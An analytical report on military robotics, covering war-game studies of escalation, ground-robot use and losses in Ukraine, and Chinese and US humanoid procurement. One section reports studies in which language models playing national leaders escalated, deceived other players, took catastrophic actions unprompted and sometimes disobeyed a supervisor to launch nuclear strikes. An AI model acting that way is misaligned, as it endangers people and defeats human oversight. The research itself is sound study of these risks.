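| Invented case | Flights a year | Chance that the rival shoots down each flight | Losses a year | Chance of a strike after each loss | Strikes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 100 | 1% | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Drones, used somewhat more | 200 | 2% | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
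| Drones, used much more | 500 | 4% | 20 | 10% | 2 |

Each loss is far less likely to lead to a strike in both drone cases. But in the last row, so many drones are lost that strikes are more than twice as common as with crewed aircraft. The experiment with seven teams is evidence only about the chance of a strike after each loss. It didn't measure how many more flights there would be, or how many more of them the rival would shoot down.

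In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to grow into a wider war, a result he calls "more but milder conflicts" (quoted in Schleusener, *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*). The book's evidence includes war games in which, according to Schleusener, participants accepted a higher risk of escalation when the forces were uncrewed. The same people who would react mildly to losing a drone may therefore be willing to send it somewhere more provocative.

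MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports Lin-Greenberg's warning about moral hazard, in which leaders take more risks because their own people will not suffer the consequences. He does not claim that drones prevent war, and he regards greater autonomy as an open question. The players in his war games lost a remotely piloted aircraft, so they did not have to wonder whether a machine had decided on its own to cross a border.

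In a review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the reviewer objects that the book never combines "more frequent" and "less escalatory" to judge the effect on total violence. The reviewer adds that the book's evidence covers single incidents, while its policy advice treats drones as if they changed whole conflicts. This criticism seems right, because a government deciding whether to buy robots would want to know how many people were likely to die over ten years, and it cannot work that out from the response to one loss.

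The review also notes the book's concession that drones reduce the "bargaining range", the set of peaceful settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries dispute land worth $100 million, and each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a war for it. If fighting would cost each of them $20 million, each expects to gain $40 million from war and would accept any settlement worth at least that much, such as an even split. If robots cut the cost of fighting to $5 million each, each expects to gain $55 million. No division of the land can give both countries that much, so cheaper fighting has eliminated the bargaining range even though neither side has become more hostile.

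This example treats all the costs of war as money and assumes that robots save both sides the same amount. It also leaves out the cost of a wider war, which would still give the two countries a reason to settle. But it shows how robots could calm the response to a border incident while making the underlying dispute harder to resolve.

### Whether robots make it easier to support a war

Lin-Greenberg cites studies that found American presidents, national security officials and the public more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft or other crewed forces. These findings support the first half of his argument, that drones increase the use of force.

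Survey experiments on drones are weaker evidence about robots that replace infantry. A drone can strike and leave within hours, and the public may never hear about it. An invasion with humanoids would put machines in foreign streets for months, along with mechanics and drivers who could be killed. People might support using robots to guard a base but oppose sending them to occupy a city.

A survey experiment could test this by describing the same invasion to everyone and changing only the force that carries it out. One group would read that soldiers would search the houses, a second that remotely controlled robots would, and a third that autonomous robots would. The researchers would also have to hold the expected number of military deaths constant in some versions, to tell whether any difference in responses came from a liking for robots or a wish to keep soldiers alive.

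A survey experiment would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% public support for an invasion with soldiers and 60% support for one with robots. It would also need to include questions about civilian deaths, because a majority that welcomed robots as a way to protect its own troops might change its mind after reading that one had shot a family at a checkpoint.

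### Language models in charge of imaginary countries

A separate group of experiments replaces the human players with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These studies test how an AI might advise a government or make decisions for it, not what happens when an army replaces its soldiers with robots.

The best-known early study is by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, act for the leaders of eight imaginary nations. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise the set-up in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The models could choose actions ranging from trade negotiations and private messages to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. A nation's attributes, such as nuclear capability, could give it an advantage over the others.

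All five models showed statistically significant escalation early in the simulations, some of it sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, but most of the models took them at least occasionally. These rare cases matter most for a government thinking of using such a system, because a model with a 1% chance of ordering a disastrous attack in each crisis would have about a 40% chance of ordering at least one over 50 crises.

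Xu and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results with 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o3-mini. According to Fujimoto and Benz, models deceived others and took catastrophic actions without being told to, and better reasoning did not reduce the problem. Some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the results are more useful for identifying a kind of failure to test for than for estimating how often current systems would fail.

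More recent studies test newer models on a wider range of decisions. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put frontier models, the most advanced available, into simulated nuclear crises and judged their reasoning to be sophisticated. That does not make them safe advisers, since a model can reason well about how to win a confrontation that a sensible government would avoid. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) added scenarios about proliferation and arms control to those about escalation. These additions are more relevant to restraint, because a model that avoids escalation in a crisis might still advise a government to arm or to leave a treaty.

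*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of 107 national security experts with those of language models in the same war game, a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The scenario included an AI weapon that could fire automatically, and the researchers varied how accurate it was and how well its crew had been trained. They found differences between the experts' behaviour and the models', so a government could not safely substitute one for the other.

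Models are sometimes less aggressive than human players. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a report from George Mason University's National Security Institute on a game about the Taiwan Strait, an AI version of the US National Security Council played defensively while a human council escalated. The AI produced long lists of recommendations covering nearly every aspect of the crisis, including evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communications. The human players concentrated on the problems they thought most urgent and made large decisions about those. One game cannot overturn the results from Rivera and Xu, but it suggests that a model's behaviour depends a good deal on its instructions and available options.

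Robots come into these simulations only indirectly. A language model that ran a country's crisis planning could order an attack by soldiers, missiles or humanoids, and the danger would lie mainly in giving the model that authority. The models that control a humanoid's movements don't decide whether its country goes to war.

### What carries over to robots on the ground

None of these experiments involved a humanoid. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) ran the nearest equivalent, a pair of games about ground vehicles, described in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted a commercial tabletop game in which American and Russian companies, units of perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers, fought each other. Players first played a baseline game and then one with robotic combat vehicles, some remotely controlled and others fully autonomous. The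 rules allowed countermeasures such as jamming.

The games were about tactics, and the players were already at war, so the results don't directly show how a crisis escalates. But players used the robotic vehicles as armed scouts and often explicitly as bait, which few commanders would do with a crewed vehicle. In a border crisis, a commander who sent out a robot to draw fire would be trying to cause the kind of incident that Lin-Greenberg's teams faced. Even if each lost robot provoked little anger, there could be many more such losses.

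Compared with crewed and fully autonomous vehicles, remotely operated ones also had clear weaknesses that the enemy could easily exploit. This complicates RAND's advice, because an army that keeps humans in charge of its machines, the arrangement RAND considers least likely to escalate, may also be the easiest to defeat.

Lin-Greenberg's result should apply best to a robot that, like his drone, is unarmed and in a friendly country with nobody nearby. If an enemy destroyed a humanoid patrolling an empty stretch of border, the robot's owner would probably respond less strongly than if the enemy had killed a human guard. But governments may find the loss of a robot harder to keep quiet than the loss of a drone in remote mountains, especially if it happens in a town where anyone can film the wreck.

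The result should apply less well to robots that hold territory. When Katunia shot down the Predator, the United States lost a machine and some intelligence, but no ground. If an attacker destroyed 50 robots guarding a bridge and then crossed it, the defender would have to respond to the loss of the bridge, so its restraint over the robots might do little to prevent escalation.

A robot can also provoke retaliation by killing someone. The experiments with lost aircraft tested how a government reacts when an enemy destroys its machine, but not how the enemy would react if that machine shot a soldier or a child. The victim's country would suffer the same loss as if a soldier had fired. It might be angrier, if people see killing by a machine as especially callous, or more cautious, if it suspects a malfunction. Its reaction could determine whether robots calm a crisis. Researchers could test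 this fairly cheaply by adding a robot to Lin-Greenberg's design and varying who fired the shot.

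## What ground robots and drones have shown in combat

The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence so far of what happens when an army sends robots to do dangerous work on the ground. Hardly any of it concerns humanoids, because nearly all the machines are low, remote-controlled vehicles on wheels or tracks, and most of them carry supplies. But the two armies have used and lost enough of them to show some clear patterns.

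### How many missions, and who counts them

Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times the 7,511 they completed in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Ukraine uses them so heavily because of the kill zone, a strip along the front where drones watch constantly and attack almost anything that moves. Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera, often straight into the target. The zone has spread to a depth of 10 to 20 kilometres, according to Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (2026). Pickups and armoured vehicles can rarely cross it, so robots carry much of the ammunition, food and water.

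The mission figures come from Ukraine's Defence Ministry, which is buying robots in bulk and wants to show that they save lives. The soldiers who report the missions also have an interest, because each one they log in Delta, the army's battlefield-management software, earns them "e-points" that they can exchange for equipment. The points system verifies missions, which makes them harder to invent. But it also rewards units for recording short runs that they might once have left out, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping.

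Ukraine's ground robots ran more missions in early 2026 mostly because more units used them. The number of these units rose from 117 in January to 230 in May (Bidochko, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, 2026), and monthly missions rose to 14,059 by May (Censor.NET, *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones*, 2026). Missions per unit changed little, averaging 64 in January and 61 in May.

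These totals cover supply and evacuation, so they do not show how often robots attack. The best breakdown comes from the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own robot battalion. Bidochko reports that about 95% of the brigade's robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2% are combat, which leaves about 3% for other work, such as laying and clearing mines. Viktor Pavlov, an officer in the battalion, gives a similar split in *UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War*, an interview with Koval (2026). Pavlov runs a school for robot operators and his unit raises money for machines, so he has reason to promote robots and little reason to understate their role in combat.

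Estimates of how many evacuations robots carry out vary more. Kabachynskyi, writing for a Ukrainian government outlet early in 2026, counted only dozens a month. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) later put the robots' share at no more than 0.3% of all medical evacuations. The 3rd Assault Brigade says robots now do all of its battlefield evacuations. The low totals and the brigade's claim can both be true if a few well-equipped units carry out most robot evacuations.

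Evacuating wounded soldiers by ground robot can be very slow. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot called Bizon took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from 12 kilometres away, a round trip averaging two kilometres an hour. An FPV drone hit the robot, and the operator briefly lost contact with it, but the soldier survived.

### Losses and the cost of a mission

Ground robots do not last long in combat. A commander in the Khartiia Corps, a National Guard formation, told reporters that a supply robot survives three or four missions near Kupiansk and 15 to 20 in other areas (NV, 2026). Another Khartiia commander said that robots used to last 12 to 15 missions (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*). Both commanders may want to stress their losses because their units need more robots.

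Other sources, with different motives, report similar losses. Late in 2025 the head of Tencore, which makes ground robots and sells the replacements, said one Ukrainian brigade was losing two to five a day. In TASS's *Battlegroup North eliminates over 60 Ukrainian ground robotic systems near Kharkov*, a Russian drone commander claimed that one division had destroyed more than 60 Ukrainian robots in November 2026, or about two a day. TASS is a Russian state news agency, and the commander was praising his own crews. The two claims concern different places and dates, but they suggest that losing a couple of robots a day is normal for a large unit in heavy fighting.

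Ukraine's figures for Russian losses are much less useful. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's own tally since 2022 is only 3,213. A robot can survive a hit, which might explain part of the gap. We can't calculate a loss rate from either figure without knowing how many robots Russia sent out.

The ministry reported that units received 1,028 robots worth 487.2 million hryvnias through one of its online marketplaces, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026). The robots varied in size and averaged about 474,000 hryvnias (roughly $11,000) each. Even the small Unitree G1 humanoid costs more. The table divides $11,000 by the lifespans the commanders gave.

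| Where the robot works | Missions before it is lost | Machine cost per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Near Kupiansk, 2026 | 3–4 | $2,750–3,670 |
| Earlier, before lifespans fell | 12–15 | $730–920 |
| Other parts of the front, 2026 | 15–20 | $550–730 |

Repairs, lost cargo and the operator's time would add to these costs, but they still look small compared with losing soldiers. Bidochko describes a soldier who spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Six robots sent to fetch him, together worth about $66,000 at the average price, were lost to Russian forces or the terrain before a seventh brought him back on a 64-kilometre mission.

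By late July, Ukraine had signed contracts for more than 22,000 robots in 2026, or about 3,100 a month. If robots were used at October's pace of missions, those deliveries would replace losses only if the average robot lasted at least ten missions. Robots remain scarce, and the commander NV quotes has been taking machine-gun robots off assault duty to carry supplies, which has forced his unit to give up some fire-support missions. The 2% figure for combat may therefore partly reflect the shortage, and might rise if supply robots became cheap and plentiful.

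### Attacking and holding positions without infantry

In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade (now a corps) attacked Russian positions near Hlyboke, north of Kharkiv, without sending infantry. *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer, 2025), a US Army analysis, describes drones that watched from above, others that laid mines, and explosive drones and ground robots that attacked alongside ground robots carrying guns. People controlled them all remotely. Russian assault groups had been using the positions to support their own attacks, and the brigade was defending against four regiments.

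The brigade's spokesman said "dozens" of machines took part in the all-drone assault, according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. A defence source told Breaking Defense that the machines included the Ratel S, a four-wheeled vehicle. The ground robots belonged to a platoon led by a 22-year-old officer, whom The Counteroffensive interviewed for *Inside the first ever all-drone assault by Ukraine*.

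The brigade called the attack a success. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault* explains that the robots were only meant to break the Russian line and prepare the way for later advances. The commanders were also testing how well the machines held up. The machines had problems with reliability, coordination and adapting to real combat, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones* concludes that no existing system can replace soldiers. The attack showed that robots could strike a position together, but it is much weaker evidence that they could hold one.

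Later claims go further but come with less detail. An all-robot attack in July 2025 ended with two Russian soldiers surrendering, according to Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering*. Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces*, citing the corps' press service, reports that in February 2026 another Khartiia unit used robots to kill ten Russians holding a position in Kupiansk. In April, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced what The Insider's *Robots in arms* (2026) calls the first capture of a position and prisoners without infantry. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* notes that it was unclear which of 22,000 recent missions he meant. He may have been describing an event that was already public.

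The best-known defensive case is a single robot with a machine gun, which Ukraine's Third Army Corps says held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025. An officer said nobody else was there. But Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, adds that the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, so about 22 times either it left its post or people went to it. The length of the mission also doesn't show how hard Russian troops tried to take the position. In effect, the robot served as a fixed gun and camera, except that its operators could move it.

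RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) finds that ground robots have serious weaknesses as infantry, but that these weaknesses matter much less when the robots carry supplies, evacuate casualties or lay mines.

### The two Phantoms

Foundation Future Industries sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine, but little else is reliably known about them. No independent account shows that either robot carried a weapon into combat or did a soldier's job at the front. LeBlanc, the company's co-founder, told CBN about a plan for two humanoids to fly around the Pacific with a drone and service it at each stop. The company is still training its robots, partly on videos of people doing the tasks. It would have good reason to publicize a strong performance in combat, so the lack of published results suggests that the trial was small or unremarkable, although military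 secrecy could also explain it.

### Why massed attacks have become costly

Drones have made it harder to concentrate troops and vehicles for an attack. A column that might once have gathered a few kilometres from the front now has to cross the whole kill zone, and its supplies must follow. In some sectors, reaching the front is more dangerous than holding a position there, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*. This helps troops who are already dug in, so by Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio, drones have probably shifted the balance towards defence in Ukraine.

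Defenders also have to move, because an attacker who cannot storm a position may still be able to cut off its supplies. Supply robots help defenders hold out. A Russian officer claims in TASS's *Ukrainian forces lose over 40 ground robotic systems in Kharkov area* that robots are the only way Ukraine can supply its scattered groups in his area, and that his crews also hunt for the operators' command posts. He has a motive to exaggerate the value of his targets, but journalists also describe a contest over supply routes. CEPA's *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth* reports that wrecked robots litter the roads to the city of Kostiantynivka. A reporter for DW watched a Ukrainian crew near Kupiansk load robots at midnight while Russian drones circled five kilometres away.

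Robots can also keep an advance supplied. The Third Army Corps says its Operation Vivaldi regained 277 square kilometres, and one of its battalion commanders says robots handled about 80% of the corps' frontline logistics, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). London Business News' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) gives a lower figure of at least 125 square kilometres. Even the larger area would fit in a square with sides of 17 kilometres. That is a real gain on a nearly static front, but the operation lasted through spring and summer, and nobody has separated the robots' contribution from that of artillery, aerial drones and infantry.

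### Operation Spiderweb and surprise attack

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russia's strategic bombers with cheap drones that did not have to cross the front. Ukrainian agents had smuggled them deep into Russia in commercial trucks, according to Hudson Institute's *Embodied AI*. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that up to 20 had been hit and about 10 destroyed. The SBU had an interest in reporting the higher number, but even ten bombers would be a very large loss to inflict with 117 small drones.

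The trucks carried the short-range drones past the air defences along the front and within range of the bombers, which were parked in the open. Guards had little reason to treat the trucks as weapons until the drones took off, and by then the drones were close enough to reach the bombers before anyone could organise a defence.

The raid gained Ukraine no territory, so it is better evidence about the risk of war in a crisis than about the difficulty of conquest. The same cheap drones that make an invasion slow and expensive can make it easier to destroy valuable forces on the first day of a war, which creates the incentive to strike first that Altmann and Sauer describe. Also in June 2025, Israel used drones it had placed in advance to attack Iranian air defences and missile launchers as part of a larger operation. Such a surprise attack is more dangerous when a powerful air force is ready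 to exploit it.

Defenders can respond by building shelters, moving aircraft and searching trucks near their bases. These measures make a repeat attack harder, but they cost far more than the drones and slow ordinary trade.

Spiderweb's main lesson for general-purpose robots is that civilian cover can defeat a defence designed to watch for military equipment. An attacker would not have to smuggle in humanoids that a country had already imported, but humanoids are too slow for a similar surprise attack unless they already work inside the base.

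### The contest between hiding and finding

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara et al., 2022) argues that drones are part of a contest dating back to the First World War, in which aircraft try to avoid detection and air defences try to find them. The paper examines the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where many observers thought drones had transformed combat. It found that the drones were vulnerable to capable air defences and electronic warfare, and did best with support from other forces and against poorly prepared opponents. It also argues that drones had not given attackers a general advantage, made weak armies equal to strong ones or ended close combat.

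In Ukraine, small drones are numerous enough to search roads and fields all day, so trucks and soldiers must now hide. Ground robots are one response. RAND notes that they are harder to spot than crewed vehicles because they are smaller and lower. But drone pilots can still see them and detect their heat, and Bidochko explains that extra armour makes a robot heavier, hotter and more expensive.

Each side keeps trying to regain the advantage. Crews switch between radio, satellite links, fibre-optic cables and relay aircraft to keep control of a robot. Since mid-2026 Russia has deployed systems that jam the frequencies used by Starlink, the satellite service many Ukrainian robots depend on. Russian drones wait beside supply routes, and Ukraine sends robots with machine guns to shoot them before a supply run. Armies have fitted crewed armoured vehicles with steel mesh and jammers, as the Hoover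 Institution describes. Russia also copies successful Ukrainian designs on a large scale, according to PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War*.

This mostly supports Calcara and colleagues, since drones have not ended close combat or made conquest easy. But a reader of their argument might expect hiders to catch up fairly soon. Kirichenko says vehicles near the front were already in extreme danger by late 2023. Near Kupiansk in 2026, the robots meant to replace those vehicles were lasting a quarter as long as before.

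### What would carry over to more capable robots

The war in Ukraine is an uncertain guide to how robots and drones would perform in another war. A robot that survives 15 missions against today's Russian drones might survive two against next year's, or 50 against an army with little drone experience. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, uses the same supply routes repeatedly and fights close to its own workshops. Bidochko warns that an army fighting abroad would have to bring its repair teams, spare parts and communications with it.

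The benefits of robots are easy to misread, partly because the same figure, up to 30%, appears in claims about both casualties and troop numbers. In a 2024 model, the Ukrainian General Staff estimated that robots could cut personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30%. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, argues that robots could reduce the number of infantry needed at the front by up to 30%, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. NV reports a plan to replace up to 30% of personnel in the hardest sectors during 2026. None of these figures measures what robots have achieved.

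Public accounts of individual missions are selective as well. Ukrainian units release videos of their successes, while Russian units show the wrecks. The Artan unit of Ukraine's military intelligence said its robots had travelled 4,258 kilometres and rescued 45 soldiers in the summer of 2026, but it did not disclose how many robots it used or how many journeys they made, so outsiders cannot work out how often a rescue failed.

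Most of the robots also depend on people. The head of Ark Robotics, another manufacturer, estimates that no more than 1% of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous, and each additional drone generally needs another operator. In November 2026 UA.News reported that a robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres by itself, which Ukrainian soldiers called a world first. The soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand. Following a known road is much easier than searching an unfamiliar house, so this is more a step towards larger supply fleets than towards robotic infantry.

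Even so, the war is influencing armies that have never fought this way. Six months after the attack near Hlyboke, the US Army's assessment recommended pairing ground robots with aerial drones and giving engineers robotic tools for breaching obstacles. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition by demonstrating new capabilities and spreading them.

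The findings about supply and survival should apply best to humanoids. A robot with legs would face the same drones, mines and jamming. At its minimum speed, Alex would take two and three-quarter hours to walk across 15 kilometres of kill zone, longer than the two hours its battery is sure to last. It would have to ride most of the way on a vehicle, which could deliver the supplies without it. Humanoids might be more useful at either end of the journey, where their hands would suit them to loading and unloading. The Kyiv School of Economics Institute lists automating these tasks among the near-term priorities for ground robots.

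There is little evidence of how well robots operate inside buildings. Wheeled and tracked robots have killed soldiers in a city and taken prisoners, but these operations do not show that a robot can climb to a third floor, check every room and tell a civilian from a soldier in hiding. They also do not show that robots could control a hostile population. The capabilities most specific to general-purpose robots have therefore been tested least in this war.

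A commander in Khartiia's Svoboda battalion told reporters that his unit can convert an assault robot into a supply robot in about two hours, because both use the same vehicle with removable modules. Presumably the unit can convert it back about as fast. These are military machines with trained operators and spare modules at hand, so a warehouse humanoid would take far longer to prepare for combat.

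## Procurement and industrial records as evidence of a build-up

Contracts, tenders and factory output can help show whether a government is arming as a precaution or only experimenting, since the two can look much alike from outside. A government that arms as a precaution buys machines it may never need, whereas Ukraine buys ground robots because it needs them at the front now.

### What a precautionary build-up would look like

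One sign of a build-up would be spending on military robots that grows faster than normal modernisation would explain. Armies replace and improve their equipment all the time, so a rise that only keeps pace with the rest of the budget means little. An army that buys one humanoid one year and four the next has quadrupled its purchases, so fast growth from a tiny base is weak evidence too.

The timing of orders would also be informative. If one country ordered 1,000 armed robots and its rival placed a similar order a few months later, the second order would look like a response. Officials might cite the rival's potential as their reason for buying. A government afraid of falling behind might also order many robots before they worked well enough to be useful.

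Each of these signs can mislead. Officials exaggerate foreign threats to win funding, and two armies may buy the same thing at the same time because a supplier has just started selling it. Small orders of immature technology are part of ordinary research. The quantity ordered is the most useful thing to know, because a laboratory needs a handful of robots and a battalion needs hundreds.

### The Chinese records that Reuters examined

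The best public evidence on China comes from a Reuters review, published in September 2026, of more than 100 Chinese documents, including military procurement notices, academic studies, patents, official publications and defence companies' materials. Reuters concluded that China's defence establishment is speeding up research into military humanoids and planning for their eventual use in war.

Military interest picked up in 2024, when the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the Chinese military's leading research university, helped run a forum with a session on humanoids. In June 2025 NUDT held a contest in which robots had to enter an area behind imaginary enemy lines, map it and locate targets. In another event, robots checked identities and patrolled a base.

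The orders were small. In May 2025 the People's Liberation Army (PLA) invited bids to supply one humanoid robot, with installation and training. Four months later, a notice with a contact address at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) sought a system to help a humanoid perceive its surroundings and handle objects. Reuters could not determine whether anyone had filled either order. In June 2026 the PLA set aside about $300,000 for a system to gather and label training data for humanoids from cameras, radar and motion sensors, including data on terrain the robots could cross.

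The data system is the most interesting of the three because it would help robots learn which rough ground they can cross, a skill warehouse robots don't need. A single robot, by contrast, could be for almost any kind of research. The PLA seems to be working on the part of a military robot that civilian industry will not supply, and software trained on such data could later be used in many machines.

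In an August 2025 paper, NUDT researchers in Xi'an modelled a more ambitious use, an assault in which two teams with six robots between them worked alongside soldiers to clear an occupied building room by room. The robots could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles. The researchers assumed equipment they thought might be available in five to ten years, and did not say what weapons the robots would carry or what they would do if they met civilians.

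By 2026 the work had spread to the arms industry. In August, Norinco, a state-owned weapons maker, published material on a full-size humanoid called Fuxi, which it said could perform sentry duty, reconnaissance and patrols. An operator can control it remotely through a separate Norinco system.

Reuters found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit. It also reported that the robots still use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

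The review shows that Chinese military institutions are interested in humanoids, but not how fast their spending is growing. Because the reporters searched specifically for documents about humanoids, nobody can tell whether 100 documents is a lot without similar searches for other technologies. Secret programmes would leave fewer public records, so the true effort may be larger.

Chinese military writers also disagree about how soon the robots will matter. A July 2025 article in the PLA's newspaper argued that humanoids might progress from support work to a main combat role, and discussed how they might receive permission to fire on a target that a human had verified. That November, Wang Yonghua, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, was more cautious, writing that military use would take longer, according to Lianhe Zaobao's report on the review. But he also expected humanoids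 to "stream onto the battlefield" if the technology improved, costs fell and factories could mass-produce them. He would in effect wait until the robots are good enough, as the theory predicts a hedging state would.

### Norinco's demonstration

Reuters' *China unveils humanoid military robot ahead of Zhuhai air show* reports that China showed a military humanoid on television on 3 December 2026, three months after the review. A robot in a helmet and body armour crawled, placed a dummy demolition charge, then knelt and waved three four-legged "robot wolves" forward. The state broadcaster, CCTV, said there were prototypes for engineering, reconnaissance and defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

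In a separate sequence, a reporter wore a motion-tracking suit and a humanoid copied her simple movements. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) says this was a different robot from the one that crawled. Global Times' *China unveils humanoid robot soldier, showcases human-machine combat integration* lists the movements as extending an arm, lowering both hands, squatting, standing up and walking forward.

A Norinco spokesman said the robot could navigate and patrol by itself using optical and radar sensors, but no independent observer has verified that. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told Global Times that, judging from the video, the robot still needed a human to steer it around obstacles. It is unclear from the accounts who or what controlled the robot while it was crawling, so even that footage, the most impressive in the video, is weak evidence of autonomy.

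The PLA had already shown a similar robot to foreigners. La Razón's *China presenta su nuevo 'terminator'* describes a combat robot, also controlled through a motion-tracking suit, at a November 2025 event for cadets from China and 13 other countries. Norinco's film came out just before China's largest air show, where arms companies look for customers and governments try to impress each other. The film is evidence that Norinco has prototypes and wants people to know about them, but very weak evidence of how many the PLA intends to buy.

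### The $24 million contract

Foundation Future Industries, the maker of Phantom, is the American company that talks most about humanoid soldiers. In April 2026, Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* reported that Foundation had recently won a $24 million Pentagon contract. Eric Trump, an investor in the company and its chief strategy adviser, said of the competition with China that "we must win this race". Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* repeated the contract figure and added that Foundation had begun tests in Ukraine.

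Both claims now look doubtful. Federal spending records list no contract with Foundation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Foundation, stipendi saltati alla startup di robot di Eric Trump* (2026). Foundation had bought Boardwalk Robotics, which held four government contracts. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) puts their total value at $3.22 million. Most of the $24 million seems to be a 2025 Navy contract held by IHMC, Boardwalk's research partner and the builder of Alex. TecnoAndroid values that contract at about €21.5 million, or a little over $24 million.

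The two Phantoms that Foundation said it had sent to Ukraine in February 2026 probably never arrived. Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied the team, told Focal News that the robots did not cross the border, and the Ukrainian defence technology organisation Brave1 confirmed that no demonstration had taken place. Mike LeBlanc, Foundation's co-founder, later wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo". In September the chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, was still describing pilot programmes in Ukraine. Smith and Brave1 have much less reason to mislead than the company does.

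Foundation's production has also fallen far short of its plans. It once aimed to build 10,000 robots by the end of 2026, but Pathak said it had deployed about ten, according to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*. The article put the capacity of its San Francisco plant at 300 to 500 robots a year, a rate at which 10,000 would take at least 20 years. The company then missed its payroll on 30 October, according to International Business Times UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal*. The Phantom MK-1 has no battery and cannot get up after a fall, according to Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*.

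Companies that sell military robots have an incentive to describe an arms race, and a rival's planners may believe them. A Chinese analyst who followed the American press in the spring of 2026 would have recorded a large new contract, tests in a war zone and a factory about to produce thousands of robots. All of this would have supported recommending that China speed up its own programme.

### What the Pentagon is buying

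The table lists the main sums that are on record for humanoids in both countries, with one contract for ordinary ground vehicles for comparison.

| Buyer | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| PLA, June 2026 | Collecting and labelling data for humanoids | About $300,000 |
| US Army, xTechHumanoid contest | Prizes and possible follow-on contracts | Up to $490,000, plus up to $1.25 million |
| US government, four contracts with Boardwalk | Robotics research | $3.22 million |
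| US Navy, 2025 contract with IHMC | Robotics research | A little over $24 million |
| US Marine Corps, June 2026 | First production order for autonomous ground vehicles | Nearly $20 million |

The four humanoid rows cover spending on research, data and prizes. Only the Marine Corps row covers equipment for a fighting force, an order for vehicles that will support air defence units (Williams, 2026, *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*). The sum is modest, enough to buy roughly 1,800 Ukrainian ground robots at the average price of about $11,000 in Ukraine's online marketplace.

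Many American ground vehicles are more complicated than the expendable ones Kyiv buys (Croxton, 2026, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*). The US Army is still at the prototype stage. In August 2026 it chose six companies to build robots that carry supplies over the last stretch to the infantry, and it plans to assess them in early 2027. Nexithon Technologies' *Ground Robots Ran 112,000 Missions This Year* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's main summary of weapons spending for the 2027 fiscal year contains no ground-robot "programme of record", meaning an established programme with its own planned funding. This finding relies on another firm's tabulation of the budget. Small projects may sit inside larger budget lines, but it would be hard to hide thousands of combat robots that way.

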